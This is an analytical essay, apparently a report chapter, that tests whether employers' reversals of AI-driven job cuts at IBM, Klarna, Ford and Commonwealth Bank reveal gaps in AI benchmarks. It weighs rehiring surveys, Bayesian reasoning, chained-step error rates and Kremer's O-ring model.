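IBM's roughly 270,000 employees take their questions about pay, leave and transfers to an AI assistant called AskHR. Press accounts of AI reversals often cite the share of requests it handled. Quartz puts that share at roughly 94% and writes that the other 6%, including situations that call for ethical judgment, "exposed the limits of full automation".

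The 94% figure does come from IBM, but the company has described it in different ways. Fortune (2024) reports it as the share of employee queries that AskHR handles. HRM Asia's *IBM CHRO* reports that Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's chief human resources officer, described it at a 2025 conference as the share of employee questions handled entirely in the system. But IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI* calls it a "94% containment rate of common questions", and Entrepreneur's *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO* reports that an IBM executive said AskHR had automated 94% of simple, routine tasks.

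Handling 94% of common questions is different from handling 94% of all questions. If 80 of every 100 questions are common and AskHR handles 94% of those, it handles about 75 of the 100. People may then have to answer 25, not six. IBM has not published the share of questions it counts as common.

"Containment" means the conversation stayed with the assistant. Like the closed chats at Klarna, it doesn't show that the employee got the right answer. IBM has some better evidence, including a 75% fall in support tickets since 2016, though tickets can also fall because employees give up. IBM also sells the software behind AskHR, so its case study is partly an advertisement.

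Quartz gives no source for the phrase about ethical judgment. IBM's own descriptions are more mundane. LaMoreaux told Fortune in 2024 that AskHR directs employees with sensitive issues to a meeting with a person, and that people still handle cases of low performance or misconduct. HRM Asia gives the example of a manager who asks about a struggling employee and may be connected with an expert in creating learning plans.

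IBM decided that people should handle these cases. LaMoreaux writes in *The CHRO's guide to AI in HR* that having humans make the final decision is one of the company's core values. For example, AI recommends pay rises, but a manager sets them. Some of the 6% would stay with people even if AskHR gave excellent advice about misconduct, so it is misleading to treat the whole 6% as a measure of what the AI could not do.

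### The 8,000 people IBM supposedly rehired

In a popular version of the story, IBM dismissed 8,000 people, mostly in human resources, and then had to hire as many back. Business Today's *Tech layoffs 2025* (2025) reports the layoffs as recent news in May 2025. People Matters' *IBM fires 8,000 for AI efficiency* dates the same number of layoffs to 2023 and adds that IBM "quietly rehires to fill the gaps".

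The figure of 7,800 probably began as a forecast. In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that over five years AI could replace about 30% of some 26,000 jobs that don't involve customers. Recruiting News Network's *IBM Will Stop Hiring Humans For Jobs AI Can Do* (2023) calculates that as 7,800 jobs. Krishna was announcing a pause in hiring for such jobs, and none of the 7,800 had yet been eliminated.

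The actual cuts in human resources were far smaller. Krishna wrote in 2023 that AI had reduced the number of HR professionals doing manual work from 700 to fewer than 50, according to Fortune (2023), so IBM can hardly have removed thousands of people from that group. Two years later he spoke of AI replacing hundreds of HR workers, and the Business Today article that gives the 8,000 figure also puts the number of HR roles replaced at about 200.

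The claim that IBM rehired the HR staff is also wrong. People Matters reports that the new jobs were "in areas far removed from traditional HR", and Business Today lists software development, marketing and sales. SHRM, an association of HR professionals, quotes Krishna's explanation that AI "does give you more investment to put into other areas". IBM therefore spent the savings on workers with different skills, which is not a reversal of the HR job cuts.

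IBM did cut thousands of jobs late in 2025, which may help explain why the story persists. Fore (2026) writes in *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs* that IBM made those cuts as it shifted its focus to faster-growing software and AI businesses.

### More entry-level jobs, with different work in them

In February 2026 LaMoreaux announced that IBM would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, and IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs* confirms the plan. LaMoreaux's reason was that without entry-level hires, there would be "no pipeline" of experienced staff in three to five years. Hiring mid-level people from competitors instead can cost 30% more, LaMoreaux said in Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026). Quartz makes the hiring sound like it had a different cause, AskHR's failures, by writing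 that IBM announced it after the 6% had exposed the limits of automation. But the 94% figure had been public since July 2024.

LaMoreaux told the audience that AI could now do most of the entry-level work of two or three years earlier, so IBM had to "rewrite every job". Junior developers, who used to spend 34 hours a week coding, now also meet clients and build new products. Junior HR staff will spend less time answering questions and more time stepping in when chatbots fall short.

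This looks much more like a redesign of jobs than a reversal. IBM would not say how many people it planned to hire, according to PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles*. The size of the increase is therefore unclear, and it may be small even if entry-level hiring triples.

IBM's best opportunity for a real reversal came in 2018. It had built AskHR, but employees preferred to call or email a person, so IBM shut down the HR phone line and email address overnight and withdrew personal HR support from first-line managers. The department's net promoter score, which runs from −100 to 100 and measures how willing people are to recommend a service, dropped from +19 to −35. IBM kept going, and LaMoreaux writes that the score began to recover after eighteen months and is now +74.

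The −35 in 2018 was not a clean measurement of AI's ability, because chatbots were far weaker than today's and IBM had also taken away a service that people liked. An outsider at the time might well have taken the score as proof that AI could not do HR work. Whether IBM reversed course depended largely on how much unhappiness it would tolerate, and LaMoreaux writes that not every company "has the culture to ride out a storm like that".

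AskHR did create some new work for people. According to HRM Asia, LaMoreaux said in 2025 that IBM needed more entry-level HR staff than before the system existed. These staff were training to answer complex questions or talking to employees who had reported a bad experience with AskHR. But IBM reports that AskHR helped cut the department's operating costs by 40% over four years, so the extra junior staff evidently did not cancel the savings.

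### Hard requests and hidden faults

IBM can usually tell which requests need a person. A question about misconduct is recognisably different from one about a payslip, so AskHR can pass it to a person and answer the rest. This work is a fairly weak bundle of tasks, in the sense used earlier, and IBM could separate them without losing much. A benchmark could represent the work reasonably well by including sensitive cases and checking whether the AI system recognises them.

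Ford's problem is harder to contain because the knowledge it lacked applied to ordinary parts as much as to unusual ones, and a design with a hidden fault looks the same as a good one. Ford could not send only the difficult 6% of its drawings to the veterans, because nobody knew which drawings those were. That may be why the design reviews are weekly and mandatory. A benchmark builder would face the same difficulty and would need either graders who already knew about the rocking engine or several years of warranty claims to check the designs against.

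## How common reversals are and what they can prove

Commonwealth Bank, Klarna, Ford and IBM are a tiny sample of the employers that have linked job cuts to AI. US employers cited AI for 121,401 announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, more than double the 54,836 for all of 2025. The count, reported in *‘AI rebounding’* (Hong, 2026), comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs.

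Nobody keeps a count of AI job cuts that employers later reversed, and Bussewitz writes that it is hard to know how common these reversals are. The available figures come from surveys and forecasts, and most of the firms that produce them sell products or services to employers that are cutting or hiring staff.

### Five surveys

Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, published two of the main surveys, *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) and *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026). Careerminds, an outplacement firm, published *AI-led layoffs* (2026). The polling from Robert Half, a staffing firm, dates from April 2026, according to CFO Brew's *Two-thirds of employers to increase hiring in H2*. SHL, which sells tests for assessing workers, published its survey in October 2026, and SmarterArticles'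 blog post *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes how SHL carried it out.

| Sponsor | Who answered | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgvue | 1,163 senior leaders in eight countries and territories | February–March 2025 | 39% had made staff redundant because of AI; 55% of those admitted wrong decisions |
| Orgvue | 300 US human resources (HR) managers | September 2025 | 32% of organisations that cut jobs for AI savings had rehired staff |
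| Careerminds | 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the past year | February 2026 | After AI-led layoffs, 33% had refilled 25–50% of the roles and 36% had refilled more than half |
| Robert Half | More than 2,000 US hiring managers | April 2026 | 32% of those who eliminated positions after adopting AI had added them back |
| SHL | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK | June–July 2026 | 16% said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back |

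Several of these results are easy to misread because the percentage applies to only part of the sample. The title of Orgvue's 2025 release refers to 55% of businesses admitting "wrong decisions", but the figure is 55% of the 39% that had made staff redundant because of AI, or about 21% of everyone surveyed. A leader who cut 100 jobs and now thinks five of those cuts were mistakes would also count as admitting "wrong decisions", even if the company never rehired anybody.

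Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* has a similar problem. It reports that "3 in 10 employers" eliminated positions after implementing AI and later added them back, which sounds like 30% of all employers. But the 32% in the table may apply only to employers that cut jobs. If so, and if about four in ten employers cut jobs, as in Orgvue's survey, the share of all employers is closer to 13%. Robert Half's other results are close to 32%. TechSpot relays an earlier figure of about 29%, with finance highest at 44%, and Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* gives 34% for Canadian employers that cut jobs.

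Careerminds found much more rehiring than Orgvue or Robert Half. More than two-thirds of its organisations had refilled at least a quarter of the roles they cut, whereas only about a third in each of the other two surveys had rehired at all. Careerminds used a looser definition of an AI layoff, which included roles lost to "technological advancements like AI", but that alone probably wouldn't double the rate. Its presentation is also slanted. Careerminds claims in one heading that 75% of organisations lost money on AI redundancies, but reports in the text below that 31% lost money and 42% broke even.

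In another Careerminds result, which gets much less attention, 21% of respondents said AI had fully replaced the roles with no operational problems, and another 66% said it had successfully replaced some of them. So about seven in eight reported at least some success, in a survey from a company that was arguing against hasty AI layoffs.

SHL's survey is the least believable of the five. Among its American respondents, 19.1% said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back. Around 160 million people work in the United States, so that share would be about 30 million people. Challenger counted about 176,000 announced cuts blamed on AI in 2025 and the first ten months of 2026. Its count leaves out cuts that employers never announced or never blamed on AI, but there would have to be about 170 times as many of those to reach 30 million. More likely, many respondents were thinking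 of something smaller, such as a chatbot that took over part of their job for a while, or they answered carelessly.

The survey also counted invitations to return, not completed rehires, and workers may not know why they lost their jobs. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) adds that a sample of employed adults leaves out anyone who lost a job to AI and is still looking for work. Those people are an important part of any estimate of the share of replaced workers who are asked back. The headline of Hong's article presents SHL's figure as that share ("Nearly 20% of U.S. workers replaced by AI are being asked back"), although the text correctly describes it as a share of all American respondents.

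Employee records are more reliable than recollections. The software company Visier examined the records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of laid-off workers return to their former employer, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). The rate had recently risen after staying fairly stable since 2018, though Visier could not tell why. The 5.3% figure includes layoffs of every kind and does not count cases where an employer fills the old job with someone new.

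The 5% and the 32% can both be right, because the first is a share of workers and the second is a share of employers. Suppose 100 companies each cut 50 jobs, and 32 of the companies later bring back eight people each. Then 32% of the companies have rehired, but 256 of the 5,000 workers have returned, which is about 5%.

### One figure for regret under two names

Many articles cite the research firm Forrester for the claim that 55% of employers regret their AI layoffs, but the number probably comes from Orgvue. In May 2025, three weeks after Orgvue's release, Shein (2025) changed Orgvue's "wrong decisions" to regret, writing in *‘We Acted Too Quickly’* that 55% of the companies that had laid off staff "now regret the decision".

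Forrester published its predictions for 2026 in late 2025. ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* reports that, according to Forrester, 55% of companies that cut staff in favour of automation regretted it. The percentage and the group match Orgvue's result, and the word "regretted" matches Shein's version of that result. ITPro gives no sample size for Forrester's figure, and Forrester's public summary, *Predictions 2026*, doesn't include the figure.

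This is strong circumstantial evidence, but neither firm has confirmed the connection, and two surveys could produce the same percentage by chance. ITPro assumes they are separate and cites Orgvue's survey as further support for Forrester's. By August 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less* (Stan, 2026) had attributed the 55% to Forrester alone and applied it to employers in general. Unless Forrester publishes a sample of its own, it is safer to count the two as one survey.

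### Forecasts of rehiring

A forecast is not evidence that anybody has been rehired, although articles often list forecasts alongside survey results. In the best-known one, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) predicted in February that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed customer service job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. Only 20% of the 321 service leaders in Gartner's own survey had reduced staff because of AI, so the predicted rehiring would involve about a tenth of service departments. The forecast will also be hard to check, because somebody has to decide which new job titles cover similar work.

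In its second forecast, made in September 2026, Gartner predicted that 30% of employees laid off because AI replaced them would need to be rehired by 2029. That is more than five times the rate Visier found for layoffs in general. When Gartner repeated the prediction in October, its headline added the condition "if Organizations Don't Overhaul Workforce Planning", so if few workers return, Gartner can say that employers took its advice. *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Gartner has also introduced a framework for this sort of planning.

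Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attribute to AI, with the jobs returning abroad or at lower pay. A later Forrester release, *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, puts the share at "over half". Human Resources Director's *When AI redundancies backfire* calls Forrester's conclusion similar to Gartner's forecast for 2027, but Forrester's requires far more rehiring to come true. With the same 100 companies that each cut 50 jobs, Gartner's forecast would be correct if 50 companies each hired one person, while Forrester's would require around 2,500 of the 5,000 jobs to come back.

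### What nobody has counted

To estimate how often AI replacements fail, a researcher would need to start with a list of job cuts, follow them all for a year or two, and record which ones lasted. These surveys instead asked people once about past cuts, and most of the published results concern the cuts that went wrong.

The surveys also don't share a definition of replacement. Orgvue asked about redundancies "as a result of deploying AI", whereas Robert Half asked about positions eliminated "after implementing AI", which requires only that the cuts came later. SHL let workers decide what had replaced them. Definitions of a reversal range from rehiring the same person, as in Visier's data, to hiring someone new to do similar work under another title.

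This evidence lacks a record of which work failed, which is its most important omission for judging benchmarks. Robert Half's survey comes closest to providing one. Of the managers whose organisations restored positions, 40% said the work needed institutional knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace, 39% cited relationship management, and 38% said it needed more human oversight and quality control than expected. These answers fit the idea that tacit and context-dependent work caused the trouble. But "institutional knowledge" is too vague to write a test from, since it could mean knowing why a customer gets a discount or whom to ring when the payroll system crashes.

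Press coverage doesn't fill the gap, because reporters hear about some outcomes much more often than others. SHL's Lucy Beaumont told Bussewitz that companies don't always publicise their reversals, since shareholders may have liked the original cuts. This makes reversals look rarer than they are. But a cut that lasts for years without incident is hardly newsworthy, which makes reversals look like the usual outcome. No one knows which effect is larger.

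Even a full count of lasting cuts wouldn't show how many succeeded. IBM kept its HR assistant after employee satisfaction collapsed, when another company might have dropped it. Some employers may accept worse service because it is cheaper.

### Other reasons to bring people back

AI may have had little to do with the original cut. In Orgvue's survey of HR managers, 43% of organisations gave economic conditions as the main reason for redundancies and 31% gave restructuring, while 69% of HR leaders said that employers were using AI to justify a broader range of changes. Gartner attributed only 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 to AI making employees more productive. Orgvue's *Fortune 500 companies struggling to deliver tangible benefits from AI* (2026), based on company filings, found that AI contributed to fewer than 10% of restructurings. Yet Tilo reports that employers cited AI for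 about 21% of the US cuts announced in 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable, because they cover different periods and AI improved in between, but they suggest that some employers blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. If such a company rehires when business picks up, the rehiring isn't evidence of what AI can or can't do.

A capable AI system can also fail because of a poor rollout. Of the companies in Orgvue's survey that made layoffs, 23% said they had relied on general assumptions about AI instead of analysing the specific roles. Tilo quotes Gartner analyst Caitlyn McDonough, who warns that many organisations decide how many people to lay off before working out what the work requires. A poor rollout may also be why Klarna's assistant at first couldn't explain rejections to customers.

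Sometimes the AI system works as intended and the employer needs people anyway. In Robert Half's survey, 39% of managers who restored positions cited increased demand, about as many as cited relationship management. Commonwealth Bank's call volumes were rising, and it was also in a dispute with a union. At a company that sells to consumers, public anger could have the same effect as union pressure.

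Cost is harder to separate from ability. TechSpot reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months and then capped what each employee could spend. Uber hadn't replaced its programmers, but a company that had might hire some back because of a similar bill, even if the AI's code was excellent. In Careerminds' survey, 55% said the technology needed more human oversight than they had expected. Oversight also costs money, but the need for it counts against the AI's ability if it arose because the system kept making mistakes.

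The model may also have been old or weak. The leaders who answered Orgvue's first survey in early 2025 were judging systems from 2024 or earlier, which were far less capable than those of late 2026. Employers that reverse course rarely wait for a better model, and about half of Careerminds' respondents said their organisation had rehired within six months.

Finally, the employer may have wanted cheaper workers all along. Forrester gives the example of Amazon's shops without checkouts, where remote workers in India did much of the work that customers thought was automated. Suppose a company cuts a job that pays $60,000, announces that AI will do it, and a year later hires someone abroad for $20,000. A survey could count this as a reversal. The new hire would be some evidence that the AI couldn't do the job alone, but the company may never have seriously tried to use AI, or the worker may be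 cheaper than the software.

### When the employer never looked at a benchmark

Even if an investigator ruled out all of these explanations and showed that the AI system failed at the work, the reversal would not necessarily discredit benchmarks, because the employer probably never consulted one. Commonwealth Bank publicly cited the number of calls its bot had taken. Ford trusted its written design requirements. The employers who told Orgvue that they had relied on general assumptions may have been going by a sales presentation or a product demonstration. In each case the reversal discredits an internal metric or a manager's guess, but the benchmark could still be sound.

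This is correct but incomplete. It rules out the explanation that employers believed the test scores and then found they were wrong, because there is very little evidence that employers made decisions that way.

A reversal can still help locate work that no test covered, whatever the employer's reasoning was. Someone who buys a house without an inspection and then finds damp in the cellar has learned nothing about how accurate inspections are, but they have a reason to check whether a standard inspection includes the cellar. If it doesn't, buyers who pay for one will miss damp cellars too.

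The equivalent check for AI is to see whether any benchmark includes the duty that the AI handled badly. If one does and models do badly on it, the benchmark was right and the employer should have consulted it. If models do well on it, the rollout or the particular product is probably at fault, although the test items might also be easier than the real work. If no benchmark includes the duty, the reversal has revealed a gap, which researchers can confirm by testing AI systems on that duty directly.

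All this depends on knowing which duty the AI system failed to perform. Betsy Summers, an analyst at Forrester, told Bussewitz that companies overlook "invisible work" such as sensing moods, holding impromptu meetings and building trust within a team. Benchmarks of separate tasks are unlikely to include impromptu meetings. But Summers was speaking generally, and did not describe a company where an AI system failed for lack of such meetings.

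### Checking a case

Five things would make a reversal good evidence of a gap in the benchmarks:

1. The AI system was in real use, doing the work for customers or colleagues.
2. Somebody has named a duty that it failed at, precisely enough for a tester to write an example.
3. The employer gave that duty back to people.
4. The evidence excludes the other causes, such as demand, cost, pressure and a poor rollout.
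5. Somebody has since tried a newer model on the same duty, and it failed as well.

A case that met only the first four conditions would still show that benchmarks had missed something at the time. The fifth is needed to show that the problem still exists, which matters more to an employer deciding what to do now.

| | AI in real use | Named failing duty | Duty given back to people | Other causes excluded | Newer model also failed |
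|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | Yes | No | No, it cancelled the cut before staff left | No, calls had risen and the union objected | Not reported |
| Klarna | Yes | Partly, explaining rejections | No, the assistant learned to do it | No, outsourced service was also poor | No, the later version could do it |
| Ford | Yes for inspection, unclear for design | Yes, finding weak points in designs | Yes, through weekly reviews | No, Ford had been losing expertise for years | Not reported |
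| IBM | Yes | No, IBM chose to keep sensitive cases with people | No, it hired for other work | No, it wanted future senior staff | No, satisfaction rose over time |

None of the four cases meets the fourth condition, so none meets all five. Ford is the most useful because the duty that failed there is specific enough to test. A benchmark builder could give an AI system designs that satisfy every written requirement, including some with a known weakness, and see whether it finds the weakness. The main doubt about Ford, in the first column, is that the company hasn't identified the AI tool that was supposed to make up for the missing engineers.

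Klarna's spokesperson told Hong that the company needed human agents "for complex, sensitive cases", which is too broad to count as a named duty. The only specific failure on record was explaining rejections, and the assistant later managed that. Klarna is therefore better evidence that gaps can close than that they last. The Commonwealth Bank and IBM cases have no named failure to look up in a benchmark, so articles that use them to show the limits of AI rely only on the fact that jobs came back, or seemed to.

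### How far a reversal should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can show how strongly a reversal alone counts as evidence. The numbers below are invented because no survey provides real ones.

In a hypothetical group of 200 employers that replaced staff with AI, 100 have a measurement gap, meaning that the job includes a duty that the AI system can't do and that no benchmark measures. Someone who knows nothing else about an employer in the group should therefore put the chance of a gap there at 50%.

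Now suppose that 20 employers in each group bring people back for ordinary reasons, such as rising demand or a union dispute, and another 20 in the group with a gap do so because of the gap. That makes 40 reversals with a gap and 20 without, so a reversal is twice as likely where there is a gap. Learning that an employer reversed therefore raises the probability that it has a gap from 50% to 67%. But only 20 of the 60 reversals happened because of a gap. The other 40 had ordinary causes, even though half of those employers also had a gap.

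A documented case of a duty the AI system failed to perform is much stronger evidence. Suppose 20 employers with a gap can document such a failure, and two employers without a gap appear to, perhaps because they blamed the AI system for a fault in how they had set it up. The evidence is then ten times as likely where there is a gap. Of the 22 employers with such evidence, 20, or 91%, have a gap.

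The general rule is to convert the starting probability into odds and multiply by how many times likelier the evidence is if there is a gap:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence with a gap ÷ chance of it without one)

A bare reversal doubles the odds, and a reversal with a documented failing duty multiplies them by ten. Applying both factors to the same employer would count the reversal twice, because the documented cases are already reversals. Someone who started at 50% would reach about 67% after a bare reversal and 91% after a documented failing duty, while someone who started at 20% would reach about 33% and 71%.

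The least certain number is the estimate that two employers without a gap would document a failing duty. An executive may blame AI's lack of human judgment rather than admit that the company miscounted its calls. If ten employers without a gap did this, the probability of a gap would be 20 out of 30, or 67%, no better than after a bare reversal. An executive's remark in an interview is therefore not enough. Good documentation would be the failed work itself, such as a chat transcript or a drawing with the flaw marked.

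The same example shows why it matters that nobody counts the cuts that last. Of the 200 employers, 140 never bring anyone back, and 60 of those 140 have a gap. Learning that a cut lasted should therefore lower the probability of a gap from 50% to 43%. A reader who hears only about the 60 reversals may conclude that two-thirds of all AI replacements run into something benchmarks missed, when the true share in this example is half.

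## Why high scores on tasks do not add up to a job

Even if a benchmark tested every duty in a job, its scores could still mislead an employer. Most benchmarks report an average over separate tasks, so failing one task lowers the score only slightly and doesn't affect the others. In a job, one early mistake can ruin all the work that depends on it, and a few difficult cases can take up much of the week.

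### Chains of steps

Suppose an AI system prepares a company's monthly accounts in 20 steps, and a mistake in any step makes the accounts wrong. If the system gets each step right 95% of the time, and mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. For a system that gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance is about 82%. A benchmark that scored the steps separately would put the two systems four points apart, but the first would get the accounts wrong in nearly two months out of three, and the second in fewer than one in five.

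In general, if each step succeeds with probability *p*, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns this around and asks how long a chain can get before its success rate falls to some level *s*:

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

If steps succeed or fail independently, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a task of 13 steps. At 99% per step, it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. A gain of one point near the top of a benchmark can therefore make much longer work possible.

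Researchers have applied similar reasoning to long tasks in general. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, as measured by human working time. If so, the tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time.

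Ord has since revised this view, concluding that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, 2026). Zhao argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the success curve cannot establish this either. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, would produce the same kind of curve.

Repeated runs give clearer evidence that an AI system's failures tend to be concentrated in certain tasks. Zhao reports that when METR ran a model on the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. This pattern would raise the chance of getting the accounts right. Suppose half the months are simple, with 99% success per step, and half are complicated, with 91%. The average is still 95%, but the accounts come out right about 48% of the time instead of 36%.

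But Zhao also found that doubling the number of steps in a problem made models less accurate on the steps that the short and long versions shared. This happened in all four experiments, which used two open reasoning models. Much of the drop seems to come from the model having to read longer lists. The problems were artificial, but the results are a reason to doubt that a system that gets 95% of separate steps right would be as accurate on the steps of a 20-step job.

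### Checking and repair

This example assumes that nobody checks the accounts until the end. If a colleague or a second AI system checks every step and fixes four out of five mistakes, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 1%. The success rate of the whole chain then rises from 36% to 82%, with no improvement in the original system. Some work can also tolerate a mistake. If the accounts are still usable with one wrong step, the original system succeeds 74% of the time without any checking.

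Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took checking to an extreme. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes just over a million moves. Language models working alone went wrong within a few hundred steps at most, so Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh AI agent and asked for repeated answers until one answer was ahead by *k* votes. If the right answer has probability *p* and there is a single wrong alternative, the vote picks the right one with probability

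*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

If each step is 95% reliable, requiring a lead of two votes raises that to 99.7%, and a chain of 20 steps then succeeds about 95% of the time. With a lead of three, the chain succeeds 99.7% of the time. The system finished the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models.

This is strong evidence against the idea that errors must pile up in long work. But each move in the puzzle is tiny and has one right answer, and a program can check whether two answers match. Few steps in office work are like that. Voting also removes only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. In the earlier truck wiring example, several AI systems given the same incomplete requirements would probably all choose the same wrong wire, so voting would not catch the mistake.

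An employer therefore needs to know both how good the AI system is and how well its work is checked. When people do the work, much of the checking happens informally, as someone doing a later step notices something wrong with an earlier one. An AI system may do this too, but a benchmark that scores each step separately gives it no chance to.

### The requests left to people

Some work, such as a service desk's, consists of requests that have little to do with each other, so a failure on one doesn't spoil the next. An average score can still mislead here, because requests take different amounts of time.

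IBM reported a figure of 94% for its HR assistant. If this means that AI resolves 94 of every 100 requests, and all requests take people equally long, 6% of the work is left for people. But if each of the other six requests takes ten times as long as one of the 94, those six account for 60 of the original 154 units of time, or 39% of the work. A department that cut its staff from 100 to six would then be 33 people short.

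If a leftover request takes *r* times as long as an ordinary one, the share of the original workload that remains is 6*r* / (94 + 6*r*).

| Time per leftover request, compared with an ordinary one | Share of original work left |
|---|---|
| Half as long | 3% |
| The same | 6% |
| Twice as long | 11% |
| Five times | 24% |
| Ten times | 39% |
| Twenty times | 56% |

The ratio of ten is only an illustration, and requests that are hard for AI aren't always slow for people. An AI system may pass a change of address to a person because it has no permission to edit the record, and the person can make the change in seconds. An accusation of bullying may take weeks to handle. An employer can find the ratio by timing a sample of the requests the AI system passes to people, preferably before deciding how many people to keep.

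The same arithmetic makes late improvements in AI more valuable than they look. If each leftover request takes ten times as long as an ordinary one and a better model resolves three of the six, the resolution rate rises only from 94% to 97%. But the work left to people falls by half, from 39% of the original workload to 19%.

### Kremer's O-ring model

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of production in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In simplified form, with each quality *q* between 0 and 1,

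output = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

The chain of steps uses the same multiplication, but here a task can be done fairly well instead of only right or wrong.

This model multiplies the quality of each task to get a job's output, whereas a benchmark average adds the scores. Suppose a job has four tasks. One AI system does all four at a quality of 0.8, and another does three perfectly and the fourth at 0.2. Both average 0.8, but the first produces an output of 0.41 and the second only 0.2. If the employer brings back a person who does one task at 0.9, output with the first system rises to just 0.46. With the second, it rises to 0.9 if the person takes the weak task. The uneven system is therefore worse at replacing everyone but much better when combined with a person. An employer that dismissed everyone and then rehired for one task may have ended up with a sensible arrangement, though this was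 an expensive way to find it.

In this model, automating part of a job can also make the rest more valuable. David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), points out that when a machine makes some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps matter more. Suppose a lawyer reviews documents and negotiates, both at a quality of 0.6. Improving negotiation to 0.7 adds 0.06 to output. If AI raises document review to 0.9, the same improvement adds 0.09. A client therefore has reason to pay more for good negotiation than before.

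Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, add a second effect, which they call focus. A worker who no longer reviews documents has more time to prepare the negotiation. aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the mathematics. A worker divides *h* hours equally among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by a constant *a*. If AI takes over *k* tasks at quality *θ*, the worker has *h*/(*n* − *k*) hours for each remaining task, and output changes as follows:

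before: (*ah*/*n*)ⁿ

after: *θ*ᵏ × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

A worker who splits a 40-hour week evenly among five tasks spends eight hours on each. If AI takes over one task, the worker can spend ten hours on each of the other four, making each 25% better. The product of those four is then 1.25⁴, or about 2.4 times what it was before. Output therefore rises as long as the AI does its task at more than 41% of the worker's former quality.

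That threshold is low because the model assumes that 25% more time makes work 25% better. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the AI needs to reach 64% of the worker's quality. If extra time doesn't help, the AI needs to match the worker's quality. Extra time probably helps a lot when a lawyer is preparing a case, and very little when somebody is reading out account balances.

More valuable work doesn't necessarily mean more jobs. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans replies that this depends partly on whether customers want more of the product when it gets cheaper or better. If they don't, fewer people will do the 10%.

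The effect of automation on a job also depends on which tasks it removes. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two occupations in which computers took over routine work. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. Gans explains that when software removes routine bookkeeping, an accounting clerk is left with exceptions and problem-solving, which fewer people can do. Removing the expert part of a job leaves work that more people can do.

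The worker's stronger position may also be temporary. An employer saves little by automating one task out of 20 if it still needs someone for the other 19, but automating the last task saves a whole salary. This is why aleximas worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job consists mostly of driving, than about management consultants, even though studies of AI exposure rank consultants as more exposed.

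### What happened to programmers' output

Software is a good place to test these arguments because programmers leave detailed records. They save changes in small bundles called commits, then open a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and add them to the main program. Eventually the team publishes a new version, called a release.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI privately. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for autocomplete tools in 2022 and agents that developers supervised in 2025.

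| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Press accounts usually compare a 180% rise in commits with a 30% rise in releases. This is slightly unfair because about 34 percentage points of the rise in commits came from autonomous agents. These agents can't publish releases themselves, so the study estimates no release effect for them. Without them, commits rose about 145%, which is still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

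To explain the pattern, Demirer, Musolff and Yang treat each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[*θA*ᵖ + (1 − *θ*)]¹ᐟᵖ, with *p* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

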